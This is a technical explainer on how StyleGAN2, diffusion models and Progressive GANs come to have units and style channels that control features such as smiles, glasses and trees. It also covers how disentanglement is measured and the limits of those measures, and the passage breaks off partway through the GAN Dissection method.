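# Neurons that control glasses, smiles and other concepts in image generators

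## How an image generator works and where its controls sit

StyleGAN2 is an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Researchers at NVIDIA published it in December 2019, and its best-known version, trained on photographs of faces, produces portraits of people who do not exist. To make a portrait, the network computes 9,088 intermediate numbers that set the strength of its internal patterns. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed only one of these numbers, listed in the supplement as channel 501 of layer 6, and the face smiled.

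Since 2018, researchers have found similar controls for eyeglasses, hair colour, trees and bedroom lamps. The first were in generative adversarial networks, the family that includes StyleGAN2, and later ones were in diffusion models, which generate images differently. These controls are useful for editing pictures. They are also relevant to the harder question of what a network learns when it learns to generate images, because no programmer put a smile control into StyleGAN2 and no label in its training data mentioned smiling. To judge what the smile channel is evidence of, we need to know what it does inside the network.

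### Two networks in competition

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a random vector z and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is a real photograph and not a product of the generator. Training plays the two off against each other over a single quantity:

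$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The left-hand term grows when D gives real photographs a high probability of being real, and the right-hand term grows when D gives generated images a low one. D is trained to increase the total and G to decrease it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They also prove that, with unlimited capacity and ideal training, generated images end up following exactly the same distribution as real ones, so D outputs a probability of one half for every image. Real training alternates small updates to each network, which doesn't guarantee this result.

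The formula contains nothing about smiles, glasses or faces. The generator only receives a signal about how to make its images harder to tell from photographs. If part of it ends up controlling smiles, that is a by-product of drawing plausible faces.

Both networks consist mainly of convolutional layers. Such a layer holds the picture-in-progress as a stack of grids of numbers. To compute a new grid, the layer slides a small window across the old ones. At each position p it takes a weighted sum of everything in the window, over all the input grids at once, then adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function φ:

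$$a_j(p) = \varphi\Big(\sum_{i,k} w_{ijk}\, a_i(p+k) + b_j\Big)$$

Here i indexes the input grids, k the positions in the window, and j the output grids. The weights are the same at every p. Each output channel is a unit, and its grid of activations is the unit's map, which shows where in the picture the unit is active. StyleGAN2's layers at 16 by 16 resolution have 512 units each, and each unit's map has 256 numbers. With a three by three window, each unit has its own 4,608 weights.

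### From random vector to portrait

In older GANs, the random vector z enters at the generator's first layer, and the layers gradually turn it into an image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced a different arrangement in the first StyleGAN, and StyleGAN2 keeps most of it.

The generator starts with z, a vector of 512 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution. The set of all such vectors is the space Z. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns z into w, another vector of 512 numbers, in the space W.

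The mapping network converts a list of 512 numbers in Z into another list of 512 numbers in W because the fixed distribution of Z can tangle concepts together. That distribution is bell-shaped, and every region of it has to produce a believable image. Suppose the training photographs contain long-haired women, short-haired women and short-haired men, but hardly any long-haired men. If hair length ran along one axis of Z and gender along another, one corner would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would penalise those images. The layout therefore has to bend until that corner disappears, which tangles hair length with gender. W doesn't have this constraint, because the mapping network determines its distribution. Karras and colleagues argue that training will tend to separate the concepts in W, because a generator can produce realistic images more easily from a well-separated code.

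Next, each layer of the generator turns w into its own set of numbers, the styles, through a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector):

$$s^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} w + b^{(\ell)}$$

Each number in s is a style channel, and it scales one unit. The smile control is one of these.

The generator starts every image from the same block of 4 by 4 by 512 numbers, which was fixed during training. The styles determine all the differences between faces except fine random detail, which the generator creates by adding a little noise at each layer. In the first StyleGAN, changing the noise moved individual hairs but left identity and pose the same.

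How a style acts on its unit changed between the two versions. The first StyleGAN normalised each map using that map's own mean and standard deviation, then multiplied it by one style number and added another. Nearly all of its images had a blob in them somewhere, rather like a water droplet, though it was often visible only in the internal maps. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced the droplets to the normalisation step and replaced it. In StyleGAN2 the style changes the weights of the convolution and leaves the maps alone. The layer first multiplies every weight that reads input map i by the style for that map,

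$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \cdot w_{ijk}$$

and then rescales the weights of each output unit j so that their squares sum to about one:

$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. The second step keeps the overall strength of the outputs steady, assuming the inputs are independent and equally strong.

Suppose an output unit reads two input maps, with a weight of 1 on each. With both styles at 1, the final weights are 0.71 and 0.71. Raising the first style to 3 changes them to 0.95 and 0.32, so the second map counts for less even though its style hasn't changed. Doubling both styles would leave the final weights the same. A style channel thus sets how much one unit counts relative to the others feeding the same convolution. With hundreds of inputs, the loss to each of the others is usually slight, but it is one reason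 not to think of the smile channel as a direct, isolated control for the mouth.

The generator repeats this at nine resolutions, doubling from 4 by 4 to 1024 by 1024. At each one, a separate layer converts the current maps to red, green and blue values, and the generator enlarges these partial images and adds them together. The colour layers also have style channels, but they skip the rescaling step, according to the supplement to the published StyleGAN2 paper (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2020). Wu and colleagues strongly perturbed the colour layers' styles and saw only colours change, not shapes or particular facial features.

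An early experiment shows roughly what each group of layers controls. Karras and colleagues took two generated faces, A and B, and regenerated A with some of its styles replaced by B's. Styles from the coarsest layers (4 by 4 and 8 by 8) transferred B's pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Styles from the middle layers (16 by 16 and 32 by 32) transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and styles from the finest layers mostly transferred B's colour scheme. The smile channel acts at 16 by 16, as this experiment would suggest.

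### Counting the controls

The intermediate numbers can be described at several levels, and the later experiments differ in the level at which they intervene. W has 512 dimensions, one vector for the whole network. Researchers often loosen this and feed a different w to each layer, for instance to mix two faces or to find a code that reproduces a real photograph closely. A 1024 by 1024 model has 18 places to put such a vector, and the resulting space, W+, has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions. The styles themselves form StyleSpace, or S. Its size follows from the widths of the layers, which Wu and colleagues tabulate:

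| Resolution | Style channels that scale units | Style channels for the RGB layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 512 | 512 |
| 8 × 8 | 512 + 512 | 512 |
| 16 × 16 | 512 + 512 | 512 |
| 32 × 32 | 512 + 512 | 512 |
| 64 × 64 | 512 + 512 | 512 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 + 256 | 256 |
| 256 × 256 | 256 + 128 | 128 |
| 512 × 512 | 128 + 64 | 64 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 64 + 32 | 32 |
| Total | 6,048 | 3,040 |

The two totals add up to 9,088. The RGB layers also scale units, but only to produce colour. Models that generate smaller images have fewer rows and so fewer controls. The bedroom model that Wu and colleagues studied has 5,376 style channels of the first kind, and their car model has 5,952.

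S has slightly fewer dimensions than W+ and far more than W. In normal use, however, it contains no more variety than W, because all 9,088 styles are fixed functions of the same 512 numbers, so the styles the network produces fill only a thin slice of S. Changing one style by hand generally gives a combination outside that slice, which no w can produce exactly. Training prepared the generator for this only in part. It built many images from two random vectors, one for the earlier layers and one for the later, but never changed a single channel within a layer. The smile edit still yields a believable face, which is a finding about the generator because nothing in the design guarantees it.

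A single coordinate of w makes a poor control because it feeds into every affine map, so a small change to it shifts styles throughout the network.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, training takes a real image $x_0$ and blends it with random noise ε to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at step 1 to almost 0 at step 1,000. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise, and training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise and, at each of the 1,000 steps, subtracts a portion of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise η:

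$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

In this formula $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal's variance that survives step t alone, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of those shares up to t, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. The network in this version is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image to coarse grids and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal resolution. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the process on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation, and added layers through which a text prompt can steer it. Many newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which treats the compressed image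 as a sequence of patches. Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs as the leading generators. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), GAN-like models had the best results in text-to-image generation for a long time, but Rombach and colleagues noted in 2021 that their successes came mostly from data of limited variety, such as faces. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) describes diffusion models as ubiquitous. This change affects the search for controls because a standard diffusion model has no w and no styles computed once per image. The same network runs many times per image, so an intervention has to specify both the layer and the steps at which it applies.

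### What counts as a neuron

Press reports and paper titles often use the word "neurons" loosely for whatever controls glasses or smiles. Strictly, a neuron in a neural network is a node that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The things researchers have adjusted to control these features fit this definition to varying degrees.

Of the generator's controls, a unit is the most like a neuron. It does exactly what a neuron does at every position of its map, so a unit at 16 by 16 resolution is a grid of 256 neurons with shared weights. Because a unit has a map, an experimenter can switch it off in one corner of the picture and leave it on elsewhere.

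A style channel is a single number, a weighted sum of the entries of w with no nonlinear function applied afterward. It scales a unit's influence everywhere in the image at once, so it can't single out one of two trees if the same unit is active for both.

A direction is a vector d that specifies how to change many numbers together, rather than a component of the network. To apply it, one replaces w with w + αd, where α sets the strength of the edit. One can do the same in S or in the activations of a layer. A single style channel is a direction in S with only one nonzero entry, so it is fair to compare single channels with broader directions.

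Sparse features come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train afterwards on the activations of a finished generator. It approximates the activation vector h at one place in a layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

The number $f_i$ measures how strongly feature i is present at that place, and adding a multiple of the vector $d_i$ to the layer strengthens the feature. $f_i$ is the output of a neuron in the autoencoder, while $d_i$ is an ordinary direction in the generator that nobody chose with a particular attribute in mind.

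"Control neuron" is a convenient term for a unit, style channel or sparse feature that changes a nameable property of the image when it is altered. The term covers some things that are not neurons and excludes directions that someone has fitted to an attribute. This distinction affects what a result can show, because a control on a single unit or style channel reflects how the generator itself divides up its computation, while a fitted direction may depend a good deal on how someone searched for it.

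### The photographs and the labels

Most of the GAN experiments use generators trained on one of two image collections. FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ), which Karras and colleagues assembled for the first StyleGAN, holds 70,000 photographs of faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Software aligned and cropped every image so that eyes and mouths fall in nearly the same place. This presumably makes it easier for a unit to specialise in one facial feature. The photographs cover a wide range of ages and accessories, but they come from Flickr and carry its biases.

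*LSUN* (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015) is larger and rougher, with roughly a million or more images for each of 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, and 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and horses. People labelled a small part of the images, and classifiers extended those labels to the rest, with about one human label for every 40 images. About 90% of the labels the researchers checked were correct, and the main mistakes included toys and computer-rendered pictures. Unlike the faces in FFHQ, the scenes and objects are not aligned and appear from all angles and distances.

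Neither collection has labels for whether a person is smiling or a lamp is on. For faces, those labels come from CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built from about 200,000 pictures of 10,000 celebrities in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. A professional labelling company marked each picture for 40 attributes. Some are concrete, such as eyeglasses, smiling and wearing a hat, but others, such as "attractive", "chubby" and "big lips", depend heavily on who is looking. Karras and colleagues trained one classifier for each attribute on a high-quality version of CelebA, and these classifiers became a standard way of scoring generated faces. When researchers report that an edit added a smile and changed nothing else, they often mean that it didn't change the other attributes on this list.

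Some attributes are also easier to score than others. Liu and colleagues' 2014 system matched the human labels 99% of the time for eyeglasses and 92% for smiling, but only 68% for big lips and 66% for an oval face. Accuracy can overstate how well a system detects rare attributes such as glasses, because always answering "no" already scores well. Even so, a measured change in smiling is much more reliable than a measured change in face shape.

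## What disentangled means and how it is measured

If an edit adds a smile and changes nothing else, the control behind it is said to be disentangled. The term has no single agreed definition, but roughly, a network is disentangled if each way its pictures vary, such as expression, eyewear or lighting, has its own variable. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give different results for the same network. A claim that one set of controls is "more disentangled" than another therefore means little unless we know which measure was used.

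### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) splits the idea into three properties, usually shortened to DCI. Disentanglement is the degree to which each variable captures at most one attribute. Completeness is the degree to which each attribute depends on only one variable. Informativeness is how well the variables together predict the attributes.

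The method needs a set of images for which both the N internal variables and the K attributes are known. For each attribute, it trains a regressor, a model that predicts the attribute from the variables. The regressor must be of a type that also gives each variable an importance score. In linear regression, this score is the size of the variable's weight. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' branchings that use the variable. The scores form a matrix R, in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of variable i for predicting attribute j.

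Each row of R describes one variable. Dividing the row by its total gives a set of proportions, and the disentanglement of the variable is one minus their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

A variable that matters for one attribute only has $D_i = 1$, and one that matters equally for all of them has $D_i = 0$. Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns:

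$$\tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i \tilde P_{ij}\log_N \tilde P_{ij}$$

Here is an invented network with three variables and three attributes:

| | Smiling | Eyeglasses | Age | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Variable 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Variable 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | |

Variable 3 is equally important for eyeglasses and age, so its proportions are both one half and $D_3 = 1 + \log_3 \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.37$. Smiling depends equally on two variables, so its completeness is also 0.37.

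The overall completeness is the plain average of the bottom row, 0.79. For overall disentanglement, Eastwood and Williams weight each variable by its share of all the importance in the matrix, so variables that predict nothing hardly count. Variables 1 and 2 each have a sixth of the total and variable 3 has two thirds, which gives 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.25, or 0.58 if the parts are not rounded first. Both scores are needed because eyeglasses and age each have perfect completeness here, yet nobody could change one without the other, since variable 3 encodes both.

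Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error. Measuring it helps rule out a code that has clean variables but contains little information, such as one with a clean variable for smiling and nothing about any other attribute.

The scores depend on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams tested their method on 200,000 computer-drawn images of teapots that varied in horizontal angle, elevation and the amounts of red, green and blue. Their models included a β-VAE and InfoGAN. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them) with extra pressure on those numbers to be independent. InfoGAN is a GAN trained so that some of its input numbers can be recovered from the image. With linear regression, InfoGAN scored 0.75 for disentanglement and the β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, their scores were nearly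 equal, at 0.91 and 0.90.

Completeness is also a flawed measure for circular attributes such as horizontal angle. An angle of 359 degrees is next to 0 degrees, and a single number on a line can't reproduce that, so the models stored the angle in several variables that resembled its sine and cosine. The resulting low score is due more to the attribute being circular than to poor organization in the network.

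DCI's main limitation for finding controls is that it only measures prediction. A regressor can pick out a variable that correlates with glasses even if increasing that variable doesn't add glasses to the image. This matters in StyleGAN2 because all the styles are computed from the same 512 numbers, and many styles are correlated. Wu and colleagues used classifier outputs in place of known attributes and found that StyleSpace scored higher than W and W+ on both disentanglement and completeness. They still had to change channels by hand to learn what each one did.

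### Path length and separability

Karras and colleagues proposed two measures of disentanglement to compare the first StyleGAN with older generators. These measures need only a generator, whereas the metrics available at the time required an encoder, a network that converts images into codes.

Perceptual path length measures how abruptly the picture changes as one moves through the space of codes. Pick two random vectors, map them into W, draw the straight line between them and generate images at two points on it that are very close together. A separate image-recognition network, calibrated on human judgments of similarity, supplies the distance d between the images. The score averages this over 100,000 samples:

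$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(\mathrm{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t)),\; g(\mathrm{lerp}(w_1, w_2; t+\epsilon))\big)\right], \quad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

Here g is the part of the generator that turns w into an image, and lerp(w₁, w₂; t) is the point a fraction t of the way from w₁ to w₂. The formula divides by ε² because d grows with the square of a small change. In Z, whose vectors all have similar lengths, the path follows an arc instead of a straight line. The measure relies on the idea that in a tangled space, features absent from both ends of a path can appear in the middle and make the path longer.

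Linear separability asks whether a flat boundary can divide the codes by attribute. Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, classified each one for an attribute such as eyeglasses and kept the half on which the classifier was most confident. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that best divides the codes of faces with the attribute from those without it. Let X be the side of the boundary on which a code falls and Y the classifier's verdict on the image. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The final score combines all 40 CelebA attributes, and the best possible value is 1:

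$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big)$$

Lower is better on both measures. For generators trained on FFHQ, the results were:

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Style-based, without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| With noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 3.54 |
| With noise inputs and style mixing in training | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

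The two metrics measure different things. Switching to styles improved separability threefold but slightly lengthened the path. Adding noise inputs then more than halved the path length and barely changed separability. A likely explanation is that, without noise, fine details such as the placement of single hairs had to shift as w changed, which lengthened the path without entangling smiles with glasses.

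Path length does not take attributes into account. A generator could change age, smile and pose together in every direction and still score well, as long as the changes were gradual. One that always drew the same face would get the best possible score, zero. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) notes that path length also reflects image quality. A straight line in W can cross regions that the mapping network never produces, where the images are poor. When Karras and colleagues measured only at the ends of the lines, the last generator's score fell from 234.0 to 195.9.

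Separability measures attributes one at a time. Two attributes can each have an excellent boundary even if the boundaries nearly coincide, in which case crossing one means crossing the other. Rare attributes also contribute little to the score, however well or badly they are separated, because there is little uncertainty about whether an image has them.

Neither measure depends on individual variables, which is more important for the search for single controls. Rotating all of W and adjusting the generator's affine maps to compensate would keep straight lines straight, flat boundaries flat and the images the same, so neither score would change. But an attribute that used to occupy one coordinate could then be spread over all 512. A good score on either measure is therefore evidence of smooth paths or clean directions, but it doesn't show whether any single coordinate controls anything.

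### Attribute dependency

Attribute dependency (AD) measures how much an edit to one attribute changes the others. Wu and colleagues introduced it to compare methods of editing generated faces. The edits being compared must be the same size, because smaller edits disturb other attributes less. They measure size by the change in the target attribute's logit, which is the classifier's raw score before it is converted into a probability. Probabilities would be unsuitable because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Faces with light and heavy lipstick can both score almost 100%, even though their logits differ.

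The procedure in Wu and colleagues' supplement begins with 500,000 generated faces, each scored for 31 attributes. The spread of logits for attribute i over these faces is its standard deviation, $\sigma(l_i)$. They choose faces that show little of the target attribute and strengthen the edit until the target's logit has moved by r standard deviations, where r is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A search by repeated halving finds the right strength for each face, to within 5% of a standard deviation. They avoid larger edits because unrealistic faces make the classifiers erratic. Then they record how far every other logit has moved. With A as the set of attributes, t as the target and k as the number of other attributes:

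$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in A \setminus t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \in A \setminus t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

The absolute-value bars are an interpretation, because the formulas that Wu and colleagues printed have none in either the preprint or the published version. Wu and colleagues almost certainly did take absolute values, however. Without them, an edit that made people look much older and much less cheerful could score as harmless if the two changes had opposite signs and cancelled out. The surrounding text also uses the phrase "magnitude of change", and the plots include a control with r = 0, in which only the noise inputs differ. Signed fluctuations in that control would largely cancel and average near zero, but the labels on the mean-AD axis run from 0.15 to 0.60.

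Suppose we edit a face towards grey hair, the grey-hair logit has a standard deviation of 2, and r is 0.5. We strengthen the edit until that logit has moved by 1. Imagine that the classifiers for four other attributes then give these results:

| Attribute | Standard deviation | Change in logit | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 4 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| Young | 2 | +1.2 | +0.60 |
| Smiling | 5 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
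| Lipstick | 3 | −0.6 | −0.20 |

Ignoring signs, the average change is 0.25 and the largest is 0.60. (With signs, the average would be only 0.10.) The full measure repeats this for thousands of faces and averages the results. The edit's main fault is changing apparent age, which the maximum shows far better than the mean. With 30 other attributes instead of four, a change of 0.60 in one of them would add only 0.02 to the mean.

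The largest of 30 noisy measurements tends to be large even when nothing has changed, so a max-AD value is hard to interpret without the r = 0 control. Neither version of AD detects changes that no classifier scores, such as a change in the background. Errors in the classifiers also affect the result, which matters when their training photographs mix attributes.

### One variable, one region, independent attributes

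People call a control "disentangled" when a single variable governs an attribute, when an edit stays within one part of the picture, or when two attributes are unrelated in the data. These are separate properties. Glasses and age are a good test of them because older people wear glasses more often.

In a hypothetical set of photographs, half the people are older, and 40% of them wear glasses, compared with 10% of the younger half. If Z had separate coordinates for glasses and age, a quarter of each group would wear glasses in the generated images, because those coordinates are independent. Z therefore has to tangle the two attributes to match these percentages, as it does when the photographs include no long-haired men.

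StyleSpace, like W, is free of this constraint. The styles for glasses and wrinkles may usually rise together, yet each may affect only its own feature when changed alone. A generator can therefore have separate controls for features that are correlated in the photographs, while its ordinary output still shows the correlation. One can test whether the controls are separate by adding glasses to a young face and checking whether the face ages.

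Wu and colleagues found single channels for eyeglasses, wrinkles and grey hair but none for "young". They attribute this to youth being correlated with all of these, so that changing it takes several channels at once. That seems right, and it means age has low completeness partly because the word covers many visible signs. Eyeglasses don't meet the strictest standard either, since more than one channel controls them. Each of those channels could still affect only eyeglasses, and so have high disentanglement, while the attribute has low completeness.

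Locality is different from disentanglement. An edit can stay entirely around the eyes and still change both the glasses frames and the size of the eyes behind them. Wu and colleagues also show two channels that act independently in the same small area, one for eye size and one for eyelashes. A convincing change of age has to affect skin and hair over much of the head, but it would still be an edit of one attribute.

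Correlation in the data can also distort DCI. If glasses correlate with age, a regressor will tend to give the glasses channel some importance for predicting age, unless other variables already predict it perfectly. This lowers the channel's disentanglement score even if turning the channel up never makes a face look older.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

StyleGAN2 is trained on images alone. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that such training can't guarantee that each attribute ends up in its own variable unless one makes further assumptions about the model and the data.

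The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two variables. Suppose a generator takes two independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $z_1$ controls glasses while $z_2$ controls smiling. Define two new numbers:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new pair is also independent and normal, because the probability of a point depends only on its distance from the centre, and $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$. A second generator could receive $u_1$ and $u_2$, compute $z_1$ and $z_2$ from them, and then do exactly what the first one did. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, but raising $u_1$ would add glasses and a smile together, and raising $u_2$ would add glasses while removing a smile. Both generators fit unlabelled images equally well, so no number of such images would give a reason to prefer one over the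 other.

Normal distributions are special in looking the same from every angle, so one might hope that other distributions escape. They don't. Locatello and colleagues convert each variable to a normal one, apply the rotation and convert back. If F converts each coordinate of z to a uniform number between 0 and 1 by means of its cumulative distribution, and Φ does the same for a normal variable, the function is

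$$f(z) = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

where A is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. The output f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every one of its coordinates depends on every coordinate of z. There are infinitely many such matrices, hence infinitely many equally good but thoroughly tangled alternatives. The theorem covers variables that are independent of one another, though Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

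This result shows only that disentanglement isn't guaranteed, so it may still occur. The two generators in the example make identical images, but one may be easier for a given network to learn. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases and say that real data may have structure that these biases can exploit.

StyleGAN2's affine maps can absorb any rotation of W, so they give no reason for an attribute to line up with a single coordinate of w. But each style scales one particular unit, and the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so a network of the same design generally couldn't undo a rotation of the styles. The design therefore singles out individual style channels, but not individual coordinates of w. Experiments are needed to show whether these channels correspond to anything people would recognise, such as a smile.

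Labels, used during or after training, also overcome the theorem's limit, as do some kinds of additional structure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists several settings where a learner can provably recover the true variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. These include data with extra information attached to each example, data ordered in time, mechanisms in which each variable affects only a few others, and restricted classes of models. Plain collections of photographs like FFHQ have no extra labels or time order.

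### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues followed the theorem with an experiment on six methods meant to produce disentangled codes without labels, all variants of the variational autoencoder. They trained each method at six strengths of its special penalty, on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds (the starting points for the random numbers used in training), for a total of 12,600 models. The images, such as plain shapes, toy figures and rendered cars, were simple enough for every attribute to be known exactly. They scored the models on six metrics, including the disentanglement part of DCI.

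The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. With a lucky seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Measures computed from unlabelled images, such as how accurately the model rebuilds them, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. With the same metric and dataset but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model 81% of the time. This fell to 59% on a different dataset, and to 55%, little better than chance, when the metric also changed.

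Five of the six metrics correlated strongly with one another on three closely related datasets of simple shapes and mildly on the other four. The sixth, modularity, did not correlate with the others, although it too measures whether each variable depends on at most one attribute. Higher scores didn't reliably mean that a later classifier needed fewer labelled examples, one of the main benefits people had expected from disentanglement.

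These percentages can't be applied directly to StyleGAN2, because the models tested were autoencoders with ten variables. They also all had the same convolutional architecture, so the experiment did not test whether a different architecture could supply the missing bias. The result about seeds is still a reason for caution, because Wu and colleagues analysed only one trained network for each dataset, and a channel that controls smiling in that network may depend partly on its seed.

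### How far to trust the scores

More recent work examines the metrics themselves. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) says the field still lacks a standard metric. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports notable disagreements among five metrics applied to the same models. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) notes that DCI and similar scores are meant for cases where the true attributes are independent. The attributes of faces in photographs are not independent.

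Joshi and colleagues ran the most systematic tests. They drew known attributes at random, built codes from them by formula rather than by training networks, and checked whether each metric scored the codes correctly. Every metric failed in at least one case. A common one, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each attribute with its best-matching variable and averages the correlations. When the attributes were strongly correlated, it gave scores as high as 0.97 to a code that mixed all of them together, because any blend of nearly identical quantities resembles each of them. It also gave a perfect score to codes that had dropped nine of ten attributes, because it includes only the pairs it can match. The separate informativeness score in DCI is designed to detect that kind of loss.

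DCI's disentanglement score can rise with the size of a code even when the code stays just as tangled. For one type of deliberately tangled code, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 variables per attribute to about 0.80 with ten. Wu and colleagues used DCI to compare StyleGAN2's spaces partly because they considered it suitable for spaces of different sizes. In their main comparison, with 31 attributes, W has about 17 variables per attribute and StyleSpace has about 290. Some of StyleSpace's lead over W could therefore come from its size, though nobody has shown that the score keeps rising at such ratios. This concern applies less to its lead over W+, which has slightly more dimensions than StyleSpace.

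Small samples can also inflate scores. With half as many variables as examples, a code of random noise scored 0.83 on the mean correlation coefficient. DCI was inflated less. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers always report a random code's score on the same test, so that readers can see how much of a result could be obtained without any learning.

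## Units that draw trees, doors and windows in Progressive GAN

A unit that is active wherever a tree appears might help draw the tree or might only be correlated with it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested which was true in networks that generate pictures of churches, kitchens and other scenes. They looked for units whose activation maps match the locations of objects, then forced groups of those units off and on and measured how the objects changed.

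The generators were Progressive GANs, an NVIDIA design that came before StyleGAN. They are called progressive because training gradually adds blocks of layers to both networks (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*). A Progressive GAN has no style channels, so an experimenter changes a unit by overwriting its map. Most of the interventions were in layer 4, which has 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 map. The images are 256 pixels wide, so each map position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

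### Matching a unit to an object

Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network to locate objects in generated images. The network assigns pixels to classes such as "tree" or "door". It was trained on photographs labelled by people and covers 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added classes for the top, bottom, left and right half of each object.

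They then enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image, marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the area of each class. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two have in common divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

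Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit u, $s_c(x)$ marks the pixels of class c in the image x, the bars count pixels, and the average runs over random images. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the areas never overlap.

The result depends on the threshold. If it is very low, the unit marks nearly the whole picture, and if it is very high, the unit marks almost nothing. Bau and colleagues chose the value at which the unit's marked area is most informative about the class:

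$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

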